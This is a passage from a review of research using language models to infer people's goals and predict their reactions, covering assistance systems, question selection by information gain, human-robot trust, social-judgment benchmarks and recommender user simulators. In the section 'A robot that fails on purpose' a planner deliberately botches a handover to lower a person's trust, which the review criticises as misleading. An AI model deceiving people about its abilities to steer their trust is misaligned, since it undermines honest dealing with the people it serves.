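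Ma and colleagues tested the full system, GOOD, on ten shopping tasks and five chores in AI2-THOR, a simulated home. They compared it with two other systems. One acted on the transcript without tracking goals. The other kept the list of goals but asked a language model which was most likely, instead of calculating likelihoods. A language-model judge and human raters both rated GOOD significantly better than this second system, which agrees with Gelpí and colleagues' finding in the restaurant experiment.

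But GOOD had little advantage over acting on the transcript. The language-model judge preferred GOOD's shopping carts, while the human evaluations showed no significant difference. On the chores, neither showed a significant difference. The tests were small, with one run per task and 13 to 19 human evaluations in each domain, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### From likelihoods to rankings

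*Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives GOOD a formal setting. In an assistance game, a human and a robot share a reward that only the human knows. The "open-universe" version allows an unknown number of goals, which can change during the conversation. A shopper might start with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to "buy vanilla cake ingredients for 12", and add "don't buy dairy". GOOD's hypotheses are therefore sets of goals instead of single sentences.

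In this framework, the reward is the number of active goals that the outcome satisfies. This is simple, but it gives a dairy allergy the same weight as a preference for vanilla. A cart with everything for a vanilla cake for 12, including milk, would score the same as a dairy-free cart for a cake of the wrong flavor.

The new version of GOOD no longer uses token probabilities. The paper's abstract still describes a language model that simulates users with different intents, but the inference step shows the model a transcript and two sets of goals and asks which better represents what the person wants. The model can also call both sets likely or both unlikely. The program samples 30% of the possible pairs and keeps score:

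1. A set that beats another gains 2 wins, and the loser gains 2 losses.
2. If both are likely, each gains 1 win. If both are unlikely, each gains 1 loss.
3. The program adds 1 to each total and treats the results, α and β, as the parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate. The estimated win rate is α / (α + β).
4. The robot acts on a set if its win rate is at least 85% and the variance of the Beta distribution is at most 0.02.

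Three straight wins are enough, since they give α = 7 and β = 1, for a win rate of 87.5% and a variance of 0.012. A set with one loss needs eight wins to reach 85%.

This method works with commercial models that don't provide token probabilities, but a win rate is not a posterior probability. If one set of goals has a 40% chance of being right and each of six others has a 10% chance, a perfect judge would choose the first set in every comparison. Its win rate would approach 100% even though it is probably wrong. Comparing more pairs also reduces the variance, even when the user has said nothing new. Because the model judges goals given the conversation, the system no longer contains a likelihood for what the person said and has returned to asking the model about goals directly, though in a more structured way.

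### Grocery carts and household chores

The evaluation used ten shopping profiles and four household ones, with six runs for each profile and method. A "full context" system chose its actions from the complete conversation without tracking goals. Another version of GOOD simply asked a language model for the most likely set of goals. The scores in this table are percentages given by a language-model judge:

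| Model and method | Shopping score | Shopping time (minutes) | Robot score | Robot time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, full context | 75.5 | 3.9 | 31.5 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GOOD with win rates | 80.4 | 5.6 | 66.4 | 13.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, GOOD with a direct question | 84.1 | 7.7 | 54.0 | 16.5 |
| o4-mini, full context | 78.3 | 3.7 | 44.6 | 4.3 |
| o4-mini, GOOD with win rates | 82.7 | 10.2 | 69.2 | 19.5 |
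| o4-mini, GOOD with a direct question | 78.3 | 43.1 | 66.8 | 54.2 |

Tracking goals helped a lot with the robot, where the full-context system often talked too much and then repeated useless actions, but it helped less with shopping. Human raters also scored some of the GPT-4.1-mini runs. They gave the full-context system 65.1% for shopping and 43.8% for the robot, compared with 74.8% and 63.5% for GOOD with win rates. GOOD with a direct question received 76.8% and 61.9%, so calculating win rates gave almost no benefit in these ratings.

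The language-model judge was less reliable than its reported correlations with human ratings suggest (0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot). On the robot runs that people also rated, the judge scored the win-rate version almost 28 points above the direct question, while people scored it less than 2 points above. The correlations match those calculated from only the three average scores in each domain, which are too few to establish much. A later version of the paper adds coding tasks and a rating for how interpretable each system's reasoning is. Under the judge's prompt, missing goal reasoning counts as a failure, so systems without a list of goals score lower on that rating by design.

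The most important limitation of both evaluations is that language models played the users. GPT-4o-mini wrote both the robot's questions and the user's answers, basing the answers on a profile. One profile describes Zoe, a busy marketing manager with a nut allergy who loves lemon drizzle cake, and includes the instruction to "behave like a normal human". People rated the carts but never told GOOD what they wanted.

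The experiments are especially favorable to the thesis version because the user was a language model role-playing a person with a goal. The thesis version's main assumption is that such a model will say what a person with that goal would say. But a real shopper may forget to mention an allergy because her family already knows about it, or ask for a cake when she mainly wants the party to go well.

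### BALI combines speech with actions

Ghose and colleagues compared GOOD with their cooking system, BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference). BALI's language model first proposes and scores possible dishes. The system then looks a few steps ahead, scores possible actions by how well they suit the likely dishes and stated preferences, and takes the first step of the best sequence. It can also ask questions.

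The researchers ran 967 simulations based on 30 recipes. Each simulated cook had two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and correctly prepared a recipe that fit both. In the open case, the robot didn't know the list of recipes. The table shows how often each system guessed correctly during a run and how many unnecessary steps the robot took, which the paper counts as mistakes.

| System | Top guess correct | Right dish in top three | Mistakes per run |
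|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 56.38% | 87.30% | 13.09 |
| Large language model alone | 45.40% | 74.87% | 11.40 |
| Actions only | 49.82% | 87.27% | 11.75 |
| GOOD | 56.69% | 89.75% | 13.44 |
| BALI, no questions | 57.50% | 98.09% | 4.90 |
| BALI with questions, small model | 75.20% | 98.77% | 4.10 |
| BALI with questions, large model | 78.90% | 98.85% | 3.12 |

GOOD was about as accurate as a small language model alone and made slightly more mistakes, so adding Bayes' rule to a language model does not guarantee a better assistant. Bayes' rule can only combine the evidence it is given, and GOOD was given none from the cook's actions. The words "sweet" and "breakfast" fit both fruit oatmeal and a fruit parfait, so they cannot identify the dish on their own. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the effect of ignoring actions than about Bayes' rule. Ghose and colleagues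 also had GOOD act only on its most probable goal, although the original passes several goals to the planner.

BALI without questions wasn't much better than GOOD at picking the right dish, but it made 64% fewer mistakes. The right dish was nearly always among its top three, and actions that suit all three are safe even when the top guess is wrong. Most of this gain probably came from planning under uncertainty, since BALI scores the dishes using a language model's judgment rather than Bayes' rule.

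When the systems had all 30 recipes, GOOD's top guess was right 49.05% of the time, compared with 53.52% for the small language model, but GOOD made fewer mistakes (4.98 against 6.20). BALI made 1.92 mistakes without asking questions and 1.64 when it could ask them. A version of BALI that also had a bank of ways to prepare each recipe made no mistakes when it could ask questions.

Two of the paper's figures for BALI are hard to reconcile. When BALI could ask questions in the open case, its last wrong guess reportedly came on average within the first 6–7% of a run, so it should have been right at least 93% of the time, but the reported accuracy is 75–79%. The number of mistakes doesn't depend on these figures and is probably the safer measure.

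The only work with people was a demonstration with three members of the research group who weren't involved in the project. They cooked with mock ingredients beside a robot arm and said their actions aloud so that the system didn't have to recognize them. One person wanted "something quick" and started a smoothie, but the robot began blending before all the ingredients were in. Another wanted "something healthy". The robot asked whether she would use the pan or the bowl. When she said the bowl, it helped her make a salad, but added an unwanted step of pouring in oil. Each step took the system 12–14 seconds. The demonstration shows that the system can run on a real robot, but three trials are too few to tell how well it infers goals.

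### How much a question is worth

Asking questions raised the small-model version of BALI from 57.50% to 75.20%, with about two questions per run. A good question is one whose answer is likely to reduce the robot's uncertainty. Researchers measure this with expected information gain, which is based on entropy:

H = −(the sum over possibilities of p × log₂ p)

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is in bits. Two equally likely goals have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. The expected information gain of a question is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the answer:

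EIG = H(goals) − the sum over answers of P(answer) × H(goals after that answer)

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to soup, oatmeal, a parfait and a smoothie, and asks, "Do you want something warm?" If the person always answers truthfully, "yes" leaves soup and oatmeal, and "no" leaves the parfait and the smoothie. Either answer reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1, so the question provides 1 bit of information.

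"Do you want soup?" provides less information on average. There is a 1 in 4 chance of "yes", which leaves no uncertainty, and a 3 in 4 chance of "no", which leaves three dishes and 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, down from 2 bits, so the question provides 0.81 bits.

There is an equivalent formula that starts from the answers:

EIG = H(answers) − the average over goals of H(answers, if the person has that goal)

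Choosing a question requires a behavior model, because a question is useful when the robot can't predict the answer now but could given the goal.

| Question | How people answer | H(answers) | H(answers) if the goal is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something warm? | Always truthfully | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Soup? | Always truthfully | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Something warm? | Truthfully 90% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
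| Shall I put some music on? | "Yes" half the time, whatever the dish | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A robot that considered only how uncertain the answer is would rate the question about music as highly as the question about warm food.

BALI uses expected information gain with two shortcuts. It decides whether to ask by comparing its entropy with a penalty for interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. This rule checks whether the robot is uncertain, but not whether any question would help. To choose the question, BALI treats all answers as equally likely. For "Do you want soup?", the average remaining entropy is then 0.5 × 1.58 = 0.79 bits and the apparent gain is 1.21 bits, which is more than a yes-or-no answer can provide. It is also more than the 1 bit for "Do you want something warm?", so in this example the shortcut picks the worse question.

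### BED-LLM: calculating the gain with a language model

BED-LLM, by Choudhury and colleagues, weights the answers by their probabilities. Its joint model multiplies the probability of each hypothesis about the user by the language model's probability of each answer, given that hypothesis and the question. In each round, the program does the following:

1. A language model writes a varied batch of hypotheses. The program also keeps earlier ones that still fit the conversation.
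2. For each hypothesis, the model estimates the probability of every answer the user has given so far. If one of these falls below a threshold, the program discards the hypothesis. It gives the rest equal weight.
3. The model writes several multiple-choice questions.
4. The program calculates the expected information gain of each question from the answer probabilities, and asks the best one.

Limiting the questions to multiple choice makes it possible to calculate the entropy of the answers, which would be very difficult for free conversation. In one of the paper's examples, the program tries to identify a famous man born in the 20th century. "Is this person European?" provides 0.80 bits of information, because the candidates split almost evenly and the answer is usually clear once the person is known. "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" provides only 0.01 bits, because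 the program would have to guess the answer even if it knew who he was.

The filter uses less of the information in the likelihoods than the choice of question does. Suppose the user says she likes slow films, and this answer has a probability of 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.30 under another. With equal priors, Bayes' rule would give the first hypothesis a probability of 76%. A filter with a threshold of 0.20 keeps both hypotheses and leaves each at 50%. Choudhury and colleagues accept this loss of information because a full Bayesian update would take many more runs of the language model, and because they don't trust the prior that the update would start from.

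They tested the parts of the system on the game 20 Questions, where the player has to identify an animal, a celebrity or a thing. There were 100 targets in each category, and another language model gave the answers. These are GPT-4o's success rates in percent:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model for its next question | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The same, with reasoning first | 62 | 63 | 49 |
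| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |
| BED-LLM, but considering only the uncertainty of the answer | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| BED-LLM, but the model picks the best candidate question | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 25 | 52 | 19 |

Without the filter, the model kept proposing hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, and for animals and things the system did worse than simple prompting. Expected information gain can't help much if the beliefs used to calculate it are wrong. GPT-4o also did worse when it chose among the candidate questions by its own judgment instead of by calculated information gain. All six language models in the test date from 2024, and newer ones may keep better track of the answers without help.

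A person's preferences are harder to identify than an animal. In the film test, each hypothesis was a paragraph describing someone's taste. The program could ask five multiple-choice questions, and its score was the average rating of the ten films it recommended. Language models again simulated the 200 users, each following a profile that the program never saw. Choudhury and colleagues report noticeably better recommendations than with simple prompting. Choosing questions only by how uncertain the answer was gave no improvement, probably because people with similar taste can still answer a question about films differently.

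When the same language model asks the questions and simulates the user, its likelihoods are almost correct by construction, because the model that predicts the answers also produces them. Choudhury and colleagues therefore also used different models for the two roles, and the benefit of BED-LLM remained. This is better evidence, because the likelihoods then contain some error. But language models learn from similar text and may make similar mistakes in predicting people, so the error could be much larger with real users.

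### OPEN keeps the likelihood outside the language model

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPEN, a system that gives the language model a smaller role. The language model suggests which features might matter to the person and words the questions, while a conventional statistical model provides the likelihood. Such models typically value each option by adding up the weights of its features, then apply noisy rationality to the person's choice between two options. A designer can see this assumption and change β. The program can also calculate the expected information gain without asking a language model how people would answer, so it doesn't need token probabilities.

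But the person has to answer in a form that the statistical model can process. Ma and colleagues criticize OPEN and similar systems for relying on structured answers, such as choices between two options. If someone says, "Nothing that would scare my daughter", a model with weights for humor and length can't use the remark until somebody adds a feature for it. The language model may also phrase a comparison misleadingly, so that the person answers a different question from the one the statistical model scores.

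BED-LLM can represent a taste such as "slow films, except when she's tired" as an ordinary sentence, but it depends on a language model to predict how someone with that taste would answer. OPEN's approach is easier to check and is the better choice when a few features cover most of what matters, as they might for a laptop. For a request like the one about the daughter, a list of features will usually leave something out, so a language model's likelihood may be worth using despite its unknown errors.

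## Predicting how people will respond to a robot

A robot can know what someone wants and still help badly, as BALI did when it recognized a smoothie but started blending too early. To avoid this, it has to predict how people will react to what it does. In *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Zhang and Soh (2023) tested whether language models can make such predictions zero-shot, meaning without training on the task. This is forward modeling, because the robot predicts a person's judgment, trust or next action rather than inferring their goal.

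### From a scene to a distribution

Zhang and Soh write z for whatever the robot needs to predict about a person. They want to estimate P(z | scene, history), where the history contains everything the person and the robot have done so far. A program turns the scene and the history into a prompt x, and the language model's P(z | x) approximates this probability.

One prompt describes a living room with six people, four of them in a group with a radius of 0.92 meters. The question is how appropriate it is for the robot to vacuum in the direction it is facing. The prompt lists five answers, from A (very inappropriate) to E (very appropriate), and the program reads the probability the language model assigns to each letter. Suppose A to E receive 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25. The predicted average rating is then 3.7 out of 5, and a predicted 85% of people would find the vacuuming at least neutral.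 Questions about trust use the numbers 1 to 7 as labels, while questions about actions use labels that stand for options such as "intervene" and "stay put".

The researchers used two models, text-davinci-003 (a version of GPT-3.5) and FLAN-T5-XXL, an open-weight model with 11 billion parameters. They tested them on three datasets:

- MANNERS-DB, which Tjomsland, Kalkan and Gunes (2020) introduced in *Mind Your Manners!*, contains simulated household scenes with a robot. For each of the 800 test cases, 15 people rated how appropriate an action would be.
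- Trust-Transfer has 189 cases. In each one, a person rated their trust in a robot on three tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and rated the three tasks again.
- SocialIQA has 1,954 test questions about situations between people, such as why Tracy bumped into Austin in a small elevator. It involves no robots.

The table compares the language models with a specialized, previously published model for each dataset. Lower numbers are better.

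| Dataset | Error measure | text-davinci-003 | FLAN-T5 | Purpose-built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANNERS-DB | Root mean square error | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Trust-Transfer | Mean absolute error | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| SocialIQA | Share of wrong answers | 0.278 | 0.181 | 0.340 |

These results are impressive for models with no task training, but the purpose-built models they were compared with weren't always strong. On SocialIQA, the comparison was with BERT-large, a much smaller language model from 2018. On MANNERS-DB, it was with a network designed to learn tasks one after another, although according to *GRACE* (Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues, 2024), a different network had performed best in the dataset's original paper. The purpose-built network still beat both language models on the half of MANNERS-DB where the robot works in a particular direction, with an error of 0.664 compared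 with 0.695 and 0.762. The raw robot datasets were also public, and Zhang and Soh couldn't inspect the language models' training data to check whether it included them.

A model can predict the average rating correctly and still get the distribution of ratings wrong. Zhang and Soh therefore divided the entropy of each model's distribution by the entropy of the human ratings, so that a ratio of 1 means the same spread. On the two halves of MANNERS-DB, text-davinci-003's distributions were too narrow, with ratios of 0.47 and 0.59, and FLAN-T5's were too broad, with ratios of 1.35 and 1.23. A robot that relied on text-davinci-003 would underestimate how often somebody objects to an action that most people accept.

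### Personal space and copied answers

The overall error on MANNERS-DB averages over large differences between actions. Zhang and Soh counted an action as acceptable if most people rated it neutral or better. Predictions from text-davinci-003 matched the majority in 96% of cases for carrying small objects, but in only 52% for mopping and 56% for vacuuming. The model labeled every acceptable case of mopping as acceptable, but more than half of the mopping cases it labeled acceptable were not.

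The researchers examined 89 of the failures on vacuuming and mopping. In 56 of them, the robot would clearly have invaded someone's personal space, for example because a person was standing where it was about to clean. When the researchers asked both models directly whether the robot's working area intruded on anybody's personal space, both got all 56 cases wrong. With chain of thought, text-davinci-003 got 15 right. In one wrong answer, it gave the nearest person's distance from the robot as 0.53 meters and the working area's measurement as 2 meters, but still answered that the robot wouldn't intrude.

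The correct answer was "yes" every time, so a model that always said "no" would also have scored zero. But the answer about the 2-meter area shows that the tested model did fail to connect the numbers with the room. Current models would probably do much better when the text gives all the distances.

FLAN-T5's poor result on Trust-Transfer had a different cause. The prompt gave the person's first trust ratings as questions followed by answers, then repeated the questions for the second round, after the person had watched the robot fail. FLAN-T5 tended to copy the earlier answers. When Zhang and Soh rewrote the ratings as ordinary sentences ("The participant rates their trust…"), FLAN-T5's error fell from 0.211 to 0.165. The change made almost no difference for text-davinci-003.

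### Planning around trust

To use these predictions, a robot weighs each possible action by how the person is likely to respond:

Value of an action = the sum over responses of P(response | scene, history, action) × (reward now + discounted value of what follows)

The language model supplies the probabilities, and a standard planning algorithm called value iteration finds the sequence of actions with the highest expected total.

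Zhang and Soh first tried this on a simulated table-clearing task from an earlier study. The robot can remove three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass, and the person can let it or step in. If she lets the robot take the glass, they gain 3 points if it succeeds and lose 9 if it fails. If she steps in, they score 0. A person who cares only about points should trust the robot with the glass if 3p − 9(1 − p) > 0, or p > 0.75, where p is the robot's chance of success. Dropping a bottle loses no points, so the robot can earn trust by clearing the bottles before it reaches for the glass.

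Over 10,000 simulated runs, the best planner using text-davinci-003 averaged 6.17 points, the same as the earlier study's planner with its hand-built trust model. Planners using FLAN-T5 averaged 5.94 to 6.10. Because the test used the earlier study's simulation code, it shows that a language model can replace the hand-built model in that simulation, but not that either model describes real people.

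### A robot that fails on purpose

The second experiment had 65 participants. A robot arm can pass a spatula, an egg whisk, a pair of scissors and a knife to someone washing up. For each object, the person either lets the robot pass it or fetches it herself. A good handover earns 1 point, a bad one loses 1, and fetching earns nothing. The participants didn't know that the robot always drops the knife, which loses 10 points. The best outcome therefore requires people to trust the robot with everything except the knife.

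It can lower their trust by deliberately handing over the dirty end of an object, at a cost of 1 point. Suppose the person has let it pass the spatula and the whisk and is about to let it pass the scissors. These are the expected points for the last two objects:

- Pass the scissors properly: 1 − 10 × P(she lets it pass the knife after a success)
- Fail on purpose: −1 − 10 × P(she lets it pass the knife after a failure)

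Failing is worthwhile if it makes her more than 20 percentage points less likely to let the robot pass the knife. The planner, using predictions from text-davinci-003, chose to fail.

The predictions were right about the direction of the effect and roughly right about its size. Eighteen of the 20 participants who saw the deliberate failure fetched the knife themselves, compared with one of the 15 who went through the same sequence with a successful handover of the scissors. With those frequencies, failing is worth −2.0 points and succeeding −8.3.

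Across all participants, 63.6% of those with the basic robot let it pass the knife, compared with 28.1% of those with the planned robot. The mean return was −4.24 points with the basic robot and −1.88 with the planned robot (p = 0.042). The basic robot passed the objects in a fixed order and ignored trust. So the experiment supports planning around trust, but a simple hand-written rule, such as "fail once if the person has trusted you twice", might have worked as well as the language model.

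For safety, the participants watched recorded videos and chose their responses in a survey instead of standing next to a robot holding a knife. Failing on purpose is also an odd way to correct people's trust, because it misleads them about the robot's ability with scissors so that they'll judge its ability with knives correctly. Zhang and Soh mention talking to the person as an alternative. A robot that said it couldn't handle knives might get the same result without losing a point.

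Nine people let the planned robot pass the knife, and seven of them cited the objects' shapes as the reason. Five of the seven had fetched the whisk themselves. The planner inferred that they wouldn't trust the robot with the knife either, so the robot went straight to the knife, and they let it. They said the whisk had a short handle and looked difficult, while the knife's handle resembled that of the spatula, which the robot had already passed. The other two had seen the robot fail with the scissors but thought the scissors were shaped too differently from the knife for that failure to be relevant. The human model didn't account for the objects' shapes.

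### Running the prediction backwards

Zhang and Soh did not infer goals, but the same kind of distribution could serve as a likelihood if the prompt stated the person's trust or goal:

P(trust | response) ∝ P(response | trust, scene) × P(trust)

P(goal | response) ∝ P(response | goal, scene) × P(goal)

The robot would again become overconfident if the predicted distributions were too narrow, and it would learn too little if they were too broad. A model that copies earlier answers would give a person's new responses almost no weight.

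Spatial errors would bias the robot's inference against specific goals. Suppose a woman tells a robot to stop vacuuming, either because she wants quiet or because it is too close to her feet. Suppose also, for illustration, that she would say "stop" 40% of the time if she wanted quiet and 80% of the time if she wanted the robot to keep its distance. With equal priors, the posterior for distance should be 67%. If the language model misses that the robot is about to run into her, it might estimate 20% instead of 80%, which would lower the posterior to 33%. The robot would then look for a quieter setting and keep moving toward her. The error doesn't cancel when the posterior is normalized, because it changes the likelihood under only one of the two goals.

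The participants who fetched the whisk are a real example of the same problem. General distrust would explain their action, but a belief that whisks are hard to pass would explain it at least as well. A model that doesn't account for handles can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Larger datasets and newer models

Later work suggests that the MANNERS-DB result made language models look somewhat better at this task than they are. Doğan and colleagues applied the same prompting method to a larger version of the dataset with 3,000 scenes and three kinds of robot. FLAN-T5 had an error of 1.30 and GPT-4o 1.37, while a small network trained on the scenes had 1.21. Errors were probably higher for every method because only about three people rated each scene, compared with about 15 in the original. GPT-4o's scores correlated better with human ratings than FLAN-T5's (0.34 compared with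 0.25), but the trained network reached 0.42.

Doğan and colleagues reduced the error to about 1.1 by adding people's explanations of their ratings, for example that the robot was too close. When they corrected GPT-4o's scores without the explanations, the error was 1.21, about the same as for the trained network. But the explanations came from people who had already given a rating, and "too close" reveals much of that rating. A robot would have to ask for such an explanation before it acted.

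Language models do better with text descriptions of simpler situations. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) repeated three earlier studies with language models in place of the participants. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.82 on what a robot should say after events such as a failed grasp, and at 0.83 on how desirable, intentional and surprising various actions were. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the agreement.

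The third study concerned actions that people judge differently when a robot performs them instead of a human. GPT-4 mostly gave the robot and the human the same score. The differences it predicted correlated with those in people's judgments at 0.64 for intentionality, but only at 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise. This is a serious gap in a model of how people respond to robots. It may be because ordinary text contains far more reactions to people than to robots.

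### What an onlooker would conclude

Sometimes a robot needs to predict what a person will infer about the robot's own goal. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, used GPT-4 as a stand-in for a human observer in 20 situations. In one, a robot called Fetch has to take a block to a place on its left or right. It picks up the block and steps left. GPT-4 has to predict whether an observer would know where the robot is going, which means predicting the result of the observer's inverse planning.

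GPT-4 did well on the plain versions. The researchers then added a sentence saying the observer could not see the robot, which made "can't say" the correct answer, and GPT-4 got one of the 20 right. The scoring was strict, since "no" is also a defensible answer for someone who sees nothing. In a video version of the Fetch case with the robot blurred out, 75% of 20 people answered "can't say" and the rest answered "no". GPT-4V, which processed images from the video, correctly reported that it couldn't see the robot but still got the question about the observer wrong, so wording alone doesn't explain the failure.

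Verma and colleagues also criticize GPT-4 for switching between "yes" and "no" when they asked it the same question ten times at temperature 2. This is weaker evidence. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.90 at temperature 1 gives it 0.75 at temperature 2, so ten samples would include both answers 94% of the time. A model of people should also give varied answers when people's own answers would vary.

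### Cameras instead of descriptions

All of these tests depend on a text that already states what is happening, but a real robot has to work that out from its sensors. When Wachowiak and colleagues gave GPT-4 video frames and dialogue instead of written summaries, the correlation between its answers and people's fell from 0.82 to 0.57. It described only half of the videos correctly. In one video it misread, a robot drove so close to people that they had to step aside, and the model did not recognize this as rude.

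Newer vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, still had trouble interpreting crowds in 2025. For *SocialNav-SUB* (2025), Munje, Tang and colleagues collected human answers to 4,968 questions about 60 real scenes of a robot moving among pedestrians. The questions covered where people were, how they moved and whether they were interacting with the robot. The models, which included GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5, also received a map of everyone's position with numbered markers, but the best of them agreed with people less often than a simple rule-based program did. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) reports a more favorable result, with 60% of the generated behavior logs matching human annotations, though it covers only one robot in one location.

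Training a model for robotics doesn't clearly help with social judgments. Weiner and Korpan (2026), in *Evaluating Social Reasoning in Embodied Vision-Language Models*, tested Gemini Robotics-ER 2.0 on recordings of a storytelling robot in people's homes. The model had to say whether the robot had made a social error, shown social skill or done neither. From the transcript alone it was right 29.6% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-4o-mini, an older general-purpose model. Random guessing would score 33%. Both models too often credited the robot with social skill when nothing notable had happened. On finer judgments, such as whether the person was engaged, Gemini scored 38.2% and GPT-4o-mini 41%. Adding a camera frame raised Gemini's score slightly on the first task but lowered it to 34.2% on the finer judgments.

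### Enjoyment, strangeness and disagreement

Feelings that people don't express are even harder to predict. Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (*When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, 2026) gave five language models transcripts of 25 older adults talking with a robot and had the models predict how each person rated the conversation. For enjoyment, the correlations between predicted and actual ratings ranged from 0.46 to 0.72. For comfort, measured by whether talking to the robot had felt strange, all five correlations were negative, from −0.44 to −0.67.

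Lockwood and colleagues think the models confused engagement with comfort. A scale scored in the wrong direction could also produce such a consistent reversal, but a small live test supports their explanation. Four lab members talked with a robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, they rated their enjoyment at 4.5 out of 5 and the strangeness at 3.5. Claude predicted 4.5 for enjoyment and 1.25 for strangeness. People can enjoy a conversation that feels strange, so a model that infers comfort from enthusiasm will underestimate the strangeness.

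The distributions are also still too narrow. *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from a robotics company, asked 100 people what a home robot should do in a total of 210 situations. For example, if someone is upset but busy working, the robot could comfort them or stay quietly nearby. Seven language models from 2026 each answered the same questions under 16 persona prompts. When the number of answers was equal, people chose an average of 4.68 different actions per situation, while the models averaged between 2.06 and 3.46.

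The action that got the most votes among GPT-5.6 Sol's personas matched a person's first choice 41.0% of the time. Even picking the most popular human answer in every situation, with hindsight, would match only 49.1%. People had marked the model's choice as inappropriate in 11.7% of cases, compared with 37.3% for random choices. This may be good enough for a robot that only has to avoid annoying people, but goal inference also needs the probabilities of the less popular responses. Some of the variation in responses comes from individuals changing their answers. When Xu and colleagues showed participants one situation twice, only 43 of 99 made the same first choice both times.

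## Simulated users in recommender systems

Recommender systems are programs that choose which films, products or posts to show someone. A film service or an online shop logs millions of choices, whereas robot designers have few records of how people react to a robot. Researchers who build recommender systems can therefore train a behavior model on some of these choices and test it on others. They call the model a user simulator because they mostly use it in place of a customer while developing another system.

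Developers of recommender systems use simulated users because a log only shows how people responded to the old system. A trial on the live site would show how people respond to a new one, but *Mirroring Users* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) notes that collecting enough data can take weeks or months. *UserSimCRS v2* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) presents a user simulation toolkit for systems that recommend through conversation. It suggests testing systems with simulated users first, then testing only the best ones with people.

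### From a profile to a click

A click simulator takes a description of the user, including her past choices, and the list of items on her screen. It gives each item a probability of being clicked, and these probabilities add up to 1. Other simulators assign probabilities to star ratings or to what the user says next.

Normally the researcher supplies the user's profile and the simulator predicts her click. If the researcher knows the click but not her taste, the same number is a likelihood:

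P(taste | click, list) ∝ P(click | taste, list) × P(taste)

The rest of the list matters as much as the click. Suppose a woman clicks on a western, and that people are four times as likely to click on a film in their favorite genre as on any other film in the list. With equal priors for westerns and comedies, the posterior depends on what else she saw:

| Films on the screen | P(this click, if she prefers westerns) | P(this click, if she prefers comedies) | Posterior for westerns |
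|---|---|---|---|
| One western, four comedies | 0.50 | 0.06 | 89% |
| Four westerns, one comedy | 0.24 | 0.13 | 65% |

Most public datasets record the items people chose but not the ones they ignored, so researchers have to guess what else was shown. People also often leave without choosing anything. The simulator in *Mirroring Users* can't represent this, because it always picks an item.

### Fine-tuning on real choices

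Wei and colleagues built training data from eight datasets, including films, books, news and games:

1. They turned each record into a short text with the user's profile, her history and a list of options labeled A, B, C and so on. Only MIND, a collection of news clicks, included the lists that people really saw. For the other datasets, the researchers hid the chosen item among others that they picked at random or with standard recommendation methods.
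2. Two language models, a small Llama 3.2 and a larger Qwen2.5, each wrote ten accounts of how the user might decide. An account covers what prompted her, what she noticed about the options and how she weighed them.
3. The small model predicted her choice after reading each account. The program favored cases where the larger model's accounts left it much more certain than its own did.
4. The program discarded cases where no account led to the real choice, on the grounds that the click might have been an accident. In the remaining cases, it paired an account that led to the right choice with one that led to a wrong choice.

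They then fine-tuned the small model on 10,000 examples. In the first stage, it learned to assign a high probability to the successful accounts and the choices that followed. The second stage used direct preference optimization, which minimizes this loss:

−log σ(k × (log [new P(accepted) / old P(accepted)] − log [new P(rejected) / old P(rejected)]))

Here "accepted" and "rejected" are the successful and unsuccessful texts in a pair, "old" refers to the model before this stage, k is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the accepted text becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

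The test lists had five items, so guessing gives 20%. The table shows percentage accuracy for four of the datasets and overall.

| Model | News (MIND) | Films (MovieLens) | Books (Goodreads) | Games (Steam) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, prompted | 19.9 | 23.3 | 27.1 | 26.2 | 22.7 |
| Llama 3.2, first stage | 27.3 | 51.5 | 74.1 | 59.8 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2, both stages | 34.0 | 67.3 | 86.9 | 70.0 | 55.0 |
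| Qwen2.5, prompted | 28.7 | 54.6 | 70.7 | 42.4 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 31.0 | 63.3 | 74.5 | 41.9 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, prompted | 34.8 | 73.6 | 82.0 | 48.1 | 47.7 |

After fine-tuning, a model with 3 billion parameters beat much larger ones overall. But on MIND, the only dataset with real lists, fine-tuning helped much less, and the model scored slightly below Gemini. News clicks may be harder to predict. Fine-tuning may also have partly taught the model to spot the item that researchers had inserted into each artificial list in the other datasets.

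The prompted scores may also be too high. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) warns that language models can memorize public recommendation data, so a correct answer may come from memory rather than from understanding the user.

The written accounts improved results more than careful case selection did. Fine-tuning on random cases gave 48.3% without accounts and 53.9% with them, and choosing the cases carefully raised this to 55.0%.

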